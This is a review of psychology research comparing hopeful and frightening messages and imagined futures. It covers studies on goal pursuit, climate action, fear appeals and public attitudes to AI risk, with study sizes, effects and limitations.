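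According to the theory, mental contrasting makes people commit to a goal when they think success is likely, and postpone it or give up when they don't. Giving up on a personal goal is often sensible, because people can then try something else. It could be a serious drawback in work on catastrophic risk, where a 10% chance of preventing a disaster may be worth years of effort. But there is some doubt about whether mental contrasting has this effect on people with low expectations. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt by Milyavskaya and colleagues in 2026 to repeat a 2012 result. Among people with low expectations, they found no significant difference between mental contrasting and an irrelevant exercise.

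*Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change* (Cole, Smith and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 comparisons and found that mental simulation had a positive effect on behaviour overall. The effect seems to depend on what people simulate. Oettingen and Mayer describe research in which students who imagined the tedious steps towards an A did better than students who imagined getting one.

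### Imagining an ideal society

Results about personal goals may not apply to imagined futures for society. A job seeker who sends more applications will probably get more offers, but nobody can bring about a good society alone, and few people expect to see their ideal one.

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when ordinary people imagine an ideal society. They took three possible effects from the sociologist Ruth Levitas: a utopia could make people want to change their society, make them more critical of it, or give them somewhere pleasant to escape to.

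In one experiment, 201 Americans either wrote about their own ideal society before answering questions or went straight to the questions. The writers were more willing (4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34) to do things like volunteer, donate or talk to their families about the need for change. They were also less satisfied with society as it is, but no keener than the others on escaping into fantasies.

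A further experiment with 197 people tested the order of the steps. Some participants described only their ideal society, some described the ideal and then the present, as in mental contrasting, and some described the present and then the ideal. Controls described only the present or an ordinary day. Participants who described only the ideal and those who described it before the present were about equally willing to act, and more willing than the controls. Those who described the present before the ideal were no more willing to act than the controls.

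Daydreaming about one's own future without considering obstacles seems to reduce effort, yet in this experiment imagining a utopia without considering obstacles worked as well as mental contrasting. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who think about an ideal society can hardly avoid comparing it with their own, so they do the contrasting without being told to. This is plausible, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two exercises.

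If the result about order holds, it raises a problem for Jungk's future workshops, which begin with complaints about the present. The workshops' practical last phase may make up for starting this way, but Fernando's experiment did not include such a phase.

### Which ideal society?

The people in these experiments invented their own utopias, which they presumably liked. A hopeful scenario usually asks readers to accept somebody else's.

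*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reported eight studies with 595 people in all. Participants imagined society in 2050 if the world had limited climate change, if abortion or marijuana laws had been relaxed, or if a religious group had gained power. They then rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education, technology, people's character and people's values. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently linked to support for the change across topics.

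This is surprising if one expects voters to care most about prosperity or safety. But the studies measured an association, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who already supports legal marijuana has a reason to imagine that it would make people kinder.

Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Greens or space invaders*, compared two ready-made utopias: a clean, green city with just enough for everyone, and a city where everyone was rich and advanced computers and robots met almost every need. Participants imagined one of them and could then give some of a $1 bonus to charity. The more people liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society and the more likely they were to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Liking the high-technology city was not linked to either.

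The donations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers randomly assigned the city each person imagined but not how much they liked it, and people who like green cities probably give more to environmental groups anyway. The second study, with 288 people, is more convincing, because those who imagined the green city reported stronger intentions to help the environment than either the high-technology group or the control group.

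The proposed reason is that people could see how they might help build the green city. They can protest, vote or buy different things, whereas they expect scientists and engineers to produce the robots, perhaps without any pressure from the public. If this is right, many hopeful accounts of advanced AI may do little to make people act. The world in Amodei's essay closely resembles the high-technology city, and it is brought about mostly by researchers, companies and regulators, so readers could find it wonderful and still see nothing to do except wait.

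### Good and bad climate futures

In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine a future in which people had dealt with climate change, or one in which they hadn't. Participants picked three pictures that matched their imagined future and then spent at least three minutes describing it. In the second study, another group wrote about the present state of the Earth. The table shows each group's average intention to take part in actions such as protests, petitions and saving energy, on a scale from 1 to 7.

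| Group | Study 1 (413 people) | Study 2 (about 440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagined a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Wrote about the present | – | 3.93 |
| Did no exercise | 3.63 | 3.35 |

Imagining the good future raised intentions in the first study but had no clear overall effect in the second. Imagining the bad future had no clear overall effect in the first study and raised intentions in the second, but no more than writing about the present did. This suggests that some of the benefit came just from spending a few minutes thinking about the problem.

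Daysh and colleagues think hope and fear work against each other. In the second study, imagining the good future made people more hopeful and less afraid, and imagining the bad one did the opposite. People who felt more of either emotion were more willing to act, so each exercise partly cancelled its own effect. Fear was more strongly linked to intentions to act in both studies. But the researchers randomly assigned the futures, not the emotions, so people who already cared about the climate may simply have felt both emotions more strongly.

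### Seventeen exercises compared

The closest thing to a direct test of hopeful against frightening futures is *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), which assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did none. Afterwards, participants rated whether they would do 12 things more or less often than now. Seven were individual actions, such as eating vegan meals, and five were collective ones, such as volunteering or donating.

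Four groups of about 375 people each did a guided imagination exercise. Two groups imagined a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change, and two imagined a good future that could result from acting on it. Within each pair, one group imagined themselves in the scene and the other imagined a fictional character.

Six of the 17 exercises raised intentions to act. Here they are in order of their estimated effect, followed by the two good futures.

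| Exercise | What participants did | Raised intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad future, oneself | Imagined living through a preventable climate future | Yes, the most |
| Letter | Wrote to a child they knew, who would read it in 2050 | Yes |
| Individual plan | Planned a change such as flying less, with its obstacles | Yes |
| Personal benefits | Listed what they would gain from acting within six months | Yes |
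| Bad future, another person | Imagined a character living through the same bad future | Yes |
| Collective plan | Planned to volunteer, donate or contact a politician | Yes |
| Good future, oneself | Imagined living in a future that climate action had improved | No |
| Good future, another person | Imagined a character living in the same good future | No |

The winning exercise made people angrier and more afraid, and made climate change seem riskier to them. The letter also made people angrier, but it raised their hope and determination too. In it, participants told the child what they were doing to leave behind a habitable planet, so they had to think of themselves as people who were doing something.

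Believing that the actions would work was neither necessary nor sufficient for people to intend to take them. Information about carbon footprints made people think that the actions would achieve more if many people took them, but it didn't make them intend to do more. Imagining oneself in the bad future made people intend to do more without making them think that the actions would achieve more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation for the green city, because the two studies asked about different beliefs. People can think that the climate would benefit if a billion people went vegan without feeling that they have any part in it.

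None of the four imagination exercises, including the bad future, clearly made people more willing to share news about climate change. Sharing intentions rose most, by 16%, when participants wrote a comment on why a headline mattered to people they knew. The letter also helped.

"No" in the table means that Sinclair and colleagues found no clear difference from the control group. The good futures may still have had a small effect that the study missed, since even the leading effects were only small to medium. The study compared each exercise with the control group, not the good futures with the bad ones. The letter's second place is also uncertain because the researchers added it and two other exercises in June 2024 but compared them with a control group from February, and people's feelings about the climate could have changed in those four months.

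All the participants already believed in climate change, more were liberal than conservative, and they answered the questions in the same sitting of about 25 minutes. Intentions are also easier to produce than effort. In a similar comparison across 63 countries, where participants had to do tedious work to get trees planted, none of the exercises increased the amount of work they did.

### Why the results differ

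Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Oettingen and Mayer looked at job offers and grades weeks or years later, whereas most of the experiments on imagined societies asked about intentions a few minutes after the exercise. Both sets of results could be right, since imagining a good future might make people intend to do more at first but do less over the following year. Testing this would require following the same people for months, which none of those experiments did.

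There is a little evidence about behaviour. *Greens or space invaders* measured charity donations, and *From imagination to activism* cites research in which people who found it easier to picture a sustainable world were also more likely to write to a ministry of the environment. But people who think about the environment a lot would probably both find such a world easier to picture and be more likely to write.

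The studies also differ in how much the imagined future leaves to be done. The good futures in Sinclair's study begin after climate action has succeeded, so participants could enjoy the result without thinking about how anyone achieved it. This is close to what Oettingen calls a fantasy. Imagining a preventable disaster shows people that something still needs to be done, and so does imagining an ideal society if it reminds them of their own society's faults.

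This would explain why a frightening future can motivate people, and it is consistent with Oettingen's work. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) reports that contrasting could lead to commitment with feared futures as well as desired ones. It may also matter that Sinclair's participants imagined a catastrophe people could still prevent. Dupuy wants people to imagine one as already certain to happen, and Sinclair's result doesn't show that this would work.

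Finally, people seem to respond when they can see their own part. Four of the six successful exercises (the letter, the two plans and the list of personal benefits) asked participants about their own actions. The two plans adapted mental contrasting, so that method worked in a test outside Oettingen's research group. The list of benefits contained no disaster, only things like better health or lower bills within six months, so cheerful content can't be the whole problem with the good futures. They were also distant and already complete, which is the more likely problem.

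This is still an interpretation, because Sinclair and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time. A better test would ask everyone to imagine the same good future in 2050, then ask half to name an obstacle and something they could do about it this month. *What could be*, a 2025 study of different types of utopian thinkers, similarly predicts that a utopia will do little to make people challenge the status quo if it lacks a blueprint for change or they don't believe it is possible.

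Boulding's workshops met half of this standard. Participants ended by promising to do something themselves, but they never had to identify what would stop them from keeping those promises. That step would have been easy to add.

It is less clear which actions a hopeful scenario should suggest to the general public when the danger is an engineered pandemic or advanced AI. Sinclair's participants could choose from 12 things that ordinary people can do about the climate, and most already knew roughly what those were. Very few people could name even three for a pandemic that hasn't begun. An official who controls a laboratory budget can imagine an outbreak that ends in three weeks and then request funding, but most readers of the same scenario are not in a position to do that.

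## Do hopeful or frightening messages about a global threat change more?

Far more people will see a poster, news story or short video than will take part in a psychologist's exercise in imagining the year 2050. They may give the message less than a minute, and reading takes less effort than imagining a future, so the results of the imagination exercises may not apply to messages. Psychologists have tested frightening messages about health since the 1950s. Research on hopeful messages about climate change is much newer, and the main review of it includes nothing from before 2010.

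### How fear could persuade people

A fear appeal describes a threat and usually recommends a way to avert it. The most widely used theory of how people respond is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

Suppose a council writes to residents that some private wells contain arsenic. A resident first judges the threat by asking whether arsenic poisoning is serious and whether their own well could contain arsenic. If either answer is no, they have little reason to read on. If both are yes, they become afraid and judge efficacy by asking whether a filter would remove the arsenic and whether they could afford and fit one.

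A resident who answers yes again buys a filter. Witte called this danger control, because it deals with the danger. But if the filter costs two months' wages, the resident can't do much about the arsenic and may reduce the fear instead, perhaps by deciding that the council exaggerates or by remembering a grandfather who drank from the well until he was ninety. This is fear control, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative Fear*, a trial of story-based warnings about alcohol, describes as a form of reactance, in which people push back against a message that frightens them.

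The second judgement is harder to pass when the threat is global. A filter protects the household that buys it, but one vegan dinner has no noticeable effect on the climate, so people can be sure they could give up meat and still doubt that it would help. Readers are even less likely to know what they could do about an engineered pandemic or advanced AI, so the theory suggests that frightening messages about these threats will often lead to fear control. However, most of the evidence for the theory comes from threats to the reader's own health, and only experiments on messages about AI can show whether the theory applies to them.

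### Fear appeals usually help a little

Organisations disagree about whether to frighten people into changing their behaviour. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American campaign group, thinks they don't work. Some psychologists argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and help only in very rare cases.

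*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in all. Those who received a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. With a difference of that size, the average person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of people in the comparison groups.

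The results fit part of Witte's theory. Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures readers that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for some researchers' stronger prediction that a fear appeal without such a statement would backfire, and they identified no other circumstances in which fear appeals did harm. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reported some negative effects.

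In experiments that included at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the most frightening messages did no worse than the moderate ones. They used only these experiments because one researcher's "moderate" may be another's "mild", which makes it difficult to compare levels of fear across studies. The result counts against another old idea, that moderate fear motivates people but extreme fear makes them look away.

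Fear appeals worked better when they stressed both how bad the harm was and that it could happen to the reader. One message about breast cancer gave the share of women who get it and then added, "You also run that risk!" Fear appeals also worked better when they asked for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for something people must keep doing, such as exercising. Many of the actions that climate campaigners want, like driving less, must be kept up.

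The finding about backfiring is weaker than it may sound. It concerns group averages, so a message could put off one reader in ten and still count as a success. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether anyone felt afraid. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the studies mostly compared more and less frightening content, rather than frightened and calm people. She also called the effect small and advised against relying on fear alone, since teaching people the skills they need would probably work better in most cases.

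Evidence about behaviour is also thin in some areas. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports generally favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and information seeking. Only one of the studies measured vaccination itself. Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, either with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine. Vaccination is a single action that protects the person who takes it, so a fear appeal should have had a good chance of working. One null result doesn't prove much, so a campaign to frighten people into preparing for a pandemic would have little evidence about behaviour to rely on.

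### A gloomy message in 63 countries

A message can also help with one goal and hinder another. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and short exercises, chosen from 36 proposals by behavioural scientists, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

The gloomy message said that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought. It warned that readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the possible terrors, and it included pictures. A more hopeful message described successful campaigns, such as the one that saved the ozone layer, and said there was still time to make a difference.

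Vlasceanu and colleagues then measured four things. People rated the accuracy of statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity" and their support for nine policies, including higher fuel taxes and more public transport. They also said whether they would post a tip about eating less meat and dairy on social media. Finally, they could get up to eight real trees planted, each by searching a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could stop whenever they liked.

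The gloomy message increased willingness to share on social media the most, by 12.1%. Nearly all the other messages increased it by less. These figures exclude people who don't use social media, about a third of the sample.

The effects on belief and policy support were much smaller. Belief rose most, by 2.3%, after an exercise that described recent disasters in the participant's region and asked how such events would affect their family and friends. Support for climate policies rose most, by 2.6%, after participants wrote a letter to a child, much like the one in Sinclair's study. One reason the effects were small is that participants already scored about 86% on belief and 72% on policy support, which left less room for an increase.

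The gloomy message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't find this kind of backfiring, but they looked at how people respond to the recommended action, and most of their evidence was about health. Smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung don't usually doubt that the disease is real, but people who already think environmentalists exaggerate may take a very alarming message about the climate as further proof.

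The message about successful campaigns raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. It also raised belief among some people who started out doubtful. So it may have worked better than the gloomy message for reaching people who weren't yet convinced, but worse for getting people to post.

### Did gloom or lack of time reduce the work?

None of the 11 messages led people to plant more trees than the control group. At least four appeared to reduce the number of trees planted, including the gloomy message, the letter and the exercise about nearby disasters.

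Vlasceanu and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that gloom makes people give up. Somebody who has just read about the end of civilisation may feel that planting one more tree is pointless. In Witte's terms, the message would have raised perceived threat and lowered perceived efficacy.

But the messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and people had signed up for a study of about 15 minutes. Imagine that everyone stops after exactly 15 minutes, that the questions take six, and that each page of numbers takes one. A person who spends one minute on Dickens has time for eight pages. A person who spends five minutes on a message has time for only four, even if the message didn't discourage them at all. (These numbers are invented and exaggerate the difference. The average across the whole study was 5.2 pages.)

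The fourth message supports this explanation. It was a flyer inviting people to join others in cutting their emissions, and 15 questions followed it. The flyer wasn't gloomy but still reduced tree planting, so despair is unlikely to be the only cause.

When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent reading, five messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy one did not. Some of the negative effects remained. This adjustment is only a partial remedy, because people decide for themselves how long to spend on a message. People who read slowly and carefully may also be willing to check numbers for longer, so the adjusted results can reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the message. A better design would give everyone the same amount of time.

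In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict how the messages would affect American participants. The scientists were better than the public at predicting effects on belief and policy support. But neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting, and a simple rule such as "nothing will have an effect" was hard to beat. Confident advice about which message will get people to work for a cause therefore deserves some suspicion, even from experts.

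### A second test of effort

Some of the participants later did another task that removed the problem with time. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,055 people from Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States who had received the same 11 messages or the Dickens passage.

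The researchers first measured how many boxes each person could click in ten seconds. In each of 24 rounds, people then chose between resting for a small donation to charity and clicking at 50% to 95% of their personal maximum for a larger one. Both options took ten seconds, so resting saved no time. In half the rounds, the money went to a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that provides food. A message that only made people more energetic should have raised their effort for both charities.

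People in the control group worked more readily for food than for the climate. The gloomy message removed this difference and raised the share of rounds in which people chose to work for the climate by about 3% relative to food.

This is weak evidence that a gloomy message can increase effort. Cutler and colleagues also estimated each person's motivation from how much a higher effort requirement put them off, and the gloomy message had no clear effect on that measure. They tested 11 messages separately, each at the usual 5% significance threshold. If none of the messages worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would still be about 43% (1 − 0.95^11). The gloomy message's *p*-value was 0.036, fairly close to the threshold.

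The comparison with food can also mislead. Suppose that without any message people work in 70% of the climate rounds and 75% of the food rounds, and that after a message they work in 70% and 72%. The climate has gained 3 points relative to food, even though people work no more for it than before. Cutler and colleagues suggest that future studies measure people before and after a message, which would solve this problem.

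Cutler and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, for misunderstanding the instructions twice or missing more than a fifth of the rounds. There are good reasons to exclude people who aren't paying attention, but if a depressing message makes some people stop bothering, excluding them would hide the effect that critics of gloom worry about. Cutler and colleagues think these exclusions may help explain why their results differ from the tree-planting ones. Another possible reason is that 61% of their participants had already planted the maximum number of trees, so the earlier task couldn't measure any extra willingness among them.

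Two other messages had more reliable effects, because they increased both the choices and the estimated motivation. One was the exercise about nearby disasters. The other described climate change as a threat to the nation's way of life and called action against it patriotic. Both present a much more local threat than the gloomy message does, and the second also states what readers would be protecting.

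### Hopeful messages have small effects

Critics sometimes call hopeful climate messages "hopium", from hope and opium, because they think such messages make people feel better without making them do anything. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim tested this in *Hopium or empowering hope* (2023) by combining 46 studies. They counted actions, intentions to act, support for policies and searching for information as engagement.

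People who felt more hope were usually somewhat more engaged, with an average correlation of 0.18. But the strength and direction of the link depended on what they felt hopeful about. The correlation was 0.40 for hope about actions they could take, and −0.40 for hope that came from thinking climate change wasn't a serious problem or would solve itself. A survey that only asks whether people feel hopeful about the climate doesn't separate these two kinds of hope.

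These correlations can't show that hope causes action. Taking part in a campaign may make people hopeful, for instance because they meet others who care. Experiments are better evidence, and the 33 attempts to make people more hopeful raised engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. With an effect that size, the average person in the hopeful group would score higher than about 53% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

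Geiger and colleagues sorted the attempts by their content.

| What people received | Number tested | Average effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A training programme or a long simulation | 2 | 0.49 |
| A message that the reader can make a difference | 2 | 0.18 |
| A message about why the problem matters | 6 | 0.12 |
| A message that society can solve the problem | 12 | 0.05 |
| A mixture of these | 8 | 0.04 |
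| A message that things can stay as they are if people act | 3 | −0.19 |

Only the first effect is clearly different from zero, and it comes from the two studies with the weakest designs. Neither had a control group, and the researchers only compared participants before and after the programme, so anything else that changed over that time could have contributed, including a wish to please the trainers. Still, it isn't surprising that hours of practice would have a larger effect than a paragraph of text.

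The most common type of hopeful message, which tells people that society can solve the problem, had almost no effect. Many hopeful scenarios make the same point at greater length, so they may have little effect too. Messages about how readers could contribute did better, although two tests are too few to rely on. One of these messages was that a government agency was likely to consider ordinary citizens' comments.

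The negative result in the last row is also hard to interpret because these three studies had no neutral message. Geiger and colleagues had to compare "the environment can stay as it is if we act" with "terrible things will happen if we don't". The first message may have discouraged people, or the second may have motivated them. Either way, this is one of the few direct comparisons between a reassuring message and a frightening one, and the frightening one did slightly better.

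It isn't clear that hope explains the successes. The messages raised hope by 0.31 standard deviations on average, but once Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual study, messages that raised hope more didn't generally raise engagement more. A message might convince people that they can do something useful, and that belief might make them both more hopeful and more active. In that case, campaigners should give people something useful to do and not worry much about whether they feel hopeful.

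There is little sign that hopeful messages make people complacent, except perhaps when they suggest that the problem isn't serious or promise only that things will stay the same. There is also no firm evidence that they make people much more active. Of the 24 experiments, 21 measured engagement straight afterwards, so they are weak evidence on whether hope helps people keep going. This is a serious gap, because people who work on a slow problem for decades may need hope more in later years than at the start. Only one of the studies looked at climate activists.

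The figures of 0.29 for fear and 0.08 for hope don't show that frightening messages work better, because the studies behind them differ. The fear studies were mostly about health, where people can often protect themselves, while all the hope studies were about the climate. Only the fear studies counted changes in attitudes, which are easier to produce than changes in behaviour. In the seven tests that measured what people did, hopeful messages had an average effect of 0.19, though the difference from the overall 0.08 could be due to chance.

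### Emotion, responsibility and creative thinking

A larger review from the University of Geneva covers emotional messages in general. Tobias Brosch, Mario Herberz and their colleagues combined 71 studies of climate communication, with 216,000 participants, to compare about 15 approaches. Emotional storytelling and messages that create wonder at nature were among the most effective, according to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*. Moral and religious messages also did well. Almost every approach had some positive effect, even though most participants saw a message only once.

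This supports using stories, but it doesn't settle whether they should be hopeful or frightening. A story about a family losing its home to a flood and a story about a village rebuilding are both emotional. Wonder is also not quite the same as hope, since people can marvel at a coral reef while expecting it to die.

The exception in the Geneva review was messages about personal and collective responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you." They had little or no effect, and Brosch thinks they may provoke resistance. That claim can sound like blame, and it isn't true of any single reader. The advice to tell people that they can make a difference is consistent with this finding, since a message like "your comment could change this rule" offers them an opportunity. It may be better to make a believable claim about one small action than a flattering one about saving the world.

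Other research suggests that the kind of fear matters. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* reports on 418 people in the UK who rated their current feelings. Those who felt more fear were more likely to support climate policies, and those who felt more dread were less likely to. This could reflect danger control and fear control, with dread as the fear of something people think they can't escape. But the study measured feelings people already had, so it can't show that a frightening message would produce the kind of fear linked to support.

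The timing of the threat may also matter. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) reports an experiment on climate messages. When the messages described the near future, frightening ones did better than hopeful ones at making people recognise the problem and feel involved in it. This fits the results for the exercise about nearby disasters. It also suggests that it is harder to warn people about threats that may be decades away, which worried Jonas too.

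Hope may be more useful when people have to work out what to do. *Climate Creativity for Action* (Spence and Burge, 2026), from the University of Nottingham, reports two studies of hope and creative thinking about climate change. The second randomly assigned people to videos meant to make them feel either hope or fear. Spence and Burge conclude that positive messages that inspire creativity may help when an action is difficult and people are likely to meet obstacles. This is plausible, since a person who wants to heat an old house without gas needs ideas as well as motivation. But comparing hope with fear can't by itself show whether hope helps people think or fear stops them, and people may not carry out the ideas they have.

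Creativity matters more in some kinds of work than in others. Most people don't need to invent anything to get vaccinated, so a clinic could give them a mildly frightening message and an appointment. But someone designing an inspection system for a future treaty may get very little from another description of the war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

### Combining a threat with a remedy

Campaigners can appeal to both fear and hope. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment by Armbruster and colleagues in which Canadian students read about climate policy. Some versions of the text described what would happen if people failed to act, and others described what acting would preserve. Each came with or without reasons to think that action would work. The version that combined bad consequences with these reasons did best, even though it made students less hopeful than the positive version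 with the same reasons.

Witte's theory predicts this result and gives writers of hopeful scenarios a reason to keep the danger in the story. A scenario about a city that stops an engineered pandemic could frighten readers by describing what would have happened if the laboratories had closed in 2036, then show how laboratory staff prevented the disaster by finding the virus in time.

The best choice also depends on what a campaigner wants people to do. The table lists the main results for each outcome.

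| Outcome | Frightening messages | Hopeful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | An exercise about nearby disasters raised it by 2.3%, the most of any message (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Examples of successful campaigns raised it among some doubtful people (Vlasceanu and colleagues) |
| Policy support | The gloomy message seemed to lower it among people with low or moderate belief (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Examples of successful campaigns raised it among people with moderate to high belief (Vlasceanu and colleagues), but the average effect of hopeful messages was too small to be sure of (Geiger and colleagues) |
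| Sharing | The gloomy message raised it by 12.1%, the most of any message (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Nearly all the other messages also raised it, but by less (Vlasceanu and colleagues) |
| Effort | The gloomy message seemed to reduce tree planting, perhaps because it took longer (Vlasceanu and colleagues), but raised effort for the climate by about 3% relative to food (Cutler and colleagues) | Examples of successful campaigns didn't clearly increase effort in either task (Vlasceanu and colleagues; Cutler and colleagues) |
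| Creativity | Fear served as the comparison with hope (Spence and Burge) | Hope may help people find ways around obstacles (Spence and Burge) |

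## What do experiments on messages about AI risk show?

Campaigners have warned the public about AI for years, with little evidence about which warnings work. Researchers have now run a handful of experiments, and in nearly all of them members of the public read a short text and answered questions straight afterwards. The experiment that comes closest to comparing hopeful messages with frightening ones is in a master's dissertation.

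### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

Johanna, then a student at Oxford, tested three articles on 1,200 Americans and posted the results on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on catastrophic risk. The study is early work, and two of its questions come from a 2023 opinion poll. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the danger. The hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed article described the danger first and then those efforts. A control group read none of the articles.

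| Outcome | How the articles compared |
|---|---|
| How large the risk seemed | The fear article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that approves drugs | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
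| Plans to read or talk about the risks | The fear and hope articles both raised them slightly |

Of those who read the fear article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The difference might have been larger if readers had found that article as credible as the others.

Average support for regulation was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be chance. The automatically generated summary under the post overstates this result by listing "greater support for AI regulation" as an effect of that article. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hope article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because readers found it more believable and came away thinking that regulation would work. This fits Witte's theory, although the experiment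 did not assign those feelings and beliefs at random.

People who felt more hopeful were less willing to support the six-month pause. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want one. Describing remedies may therefore increase support for a regulator but reduce support for more drastic measures.

None of the articles described a good future. The hope article described people reducing a danger, but not what life would be like after they succeeded. It also explained the danger, which may be why it raised support for regulation at all. So the experiment gives some evidence about the effect of adding a remedy to a warning, but very little about the effect of stories in which AI cures diseases and makes everyone rich.

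Johanna, who had not run a study of this kind before and had only a summer to write it up, asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and difficulty choosing the statistical analysis led to "a bit of a mess". In the comments, a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so some other property of an article could have caused the differences. For example, the hope article might have looked more credible because it was better written.

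### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. If so, frightening scenarios would have a drawback that an experiment measuring only fear would not detect.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, either all about existential risk, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

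The existential-risk headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that asked about it. People still thought present harms were more likely, whatever they had read.

The effects on concern about present harms were inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk became slightly more convinced that AI could also cause present harms. In the second, such readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics had feared. This drop just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of tests (*p* = 0.051), and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. Reading about existential risk may therefore distract people slightly from present harms on some questions, but a large effect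 looks unlikely.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The qualification matters because a person can worry about both fake videos and extinction, but an agency with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

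Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition. The results in the article itself are about beliefs, so they don't show whether the headlines would lead anyone to act.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

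Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-to-last in most age groups and other subgroups. The proposed explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. All three reasons are plausible, but the survey didn't test any of them. People might also have thought that a petition could protect children from chatbots but couldn't do much about extinction.

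This result doesn't necessarily contradict the dissertation, in which an article about catastrophe raised support for regulation and a pause. The existential-risk messages ranked last, but Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no messages, so they can't say whether those messages would have discouraged people, done nothing or helped a little.

Wording also affected the ranking. One message about mental health ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") did so badly that it pulled down its whole theme. Each theme had only three messages, so a differently worded extinction warning might have placed higher. Ranking first also doesn't guarantee that a message will lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

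The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank CFG. They say they want to mobilise the public so that governments will regulate AI, and the ranking supports the strategy they recommend. All six themes were risks, so the test doesn't show how well a hopeful message would have done.

### A warning with a real case in it

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script from moment to moment as they listen. The firm tested separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

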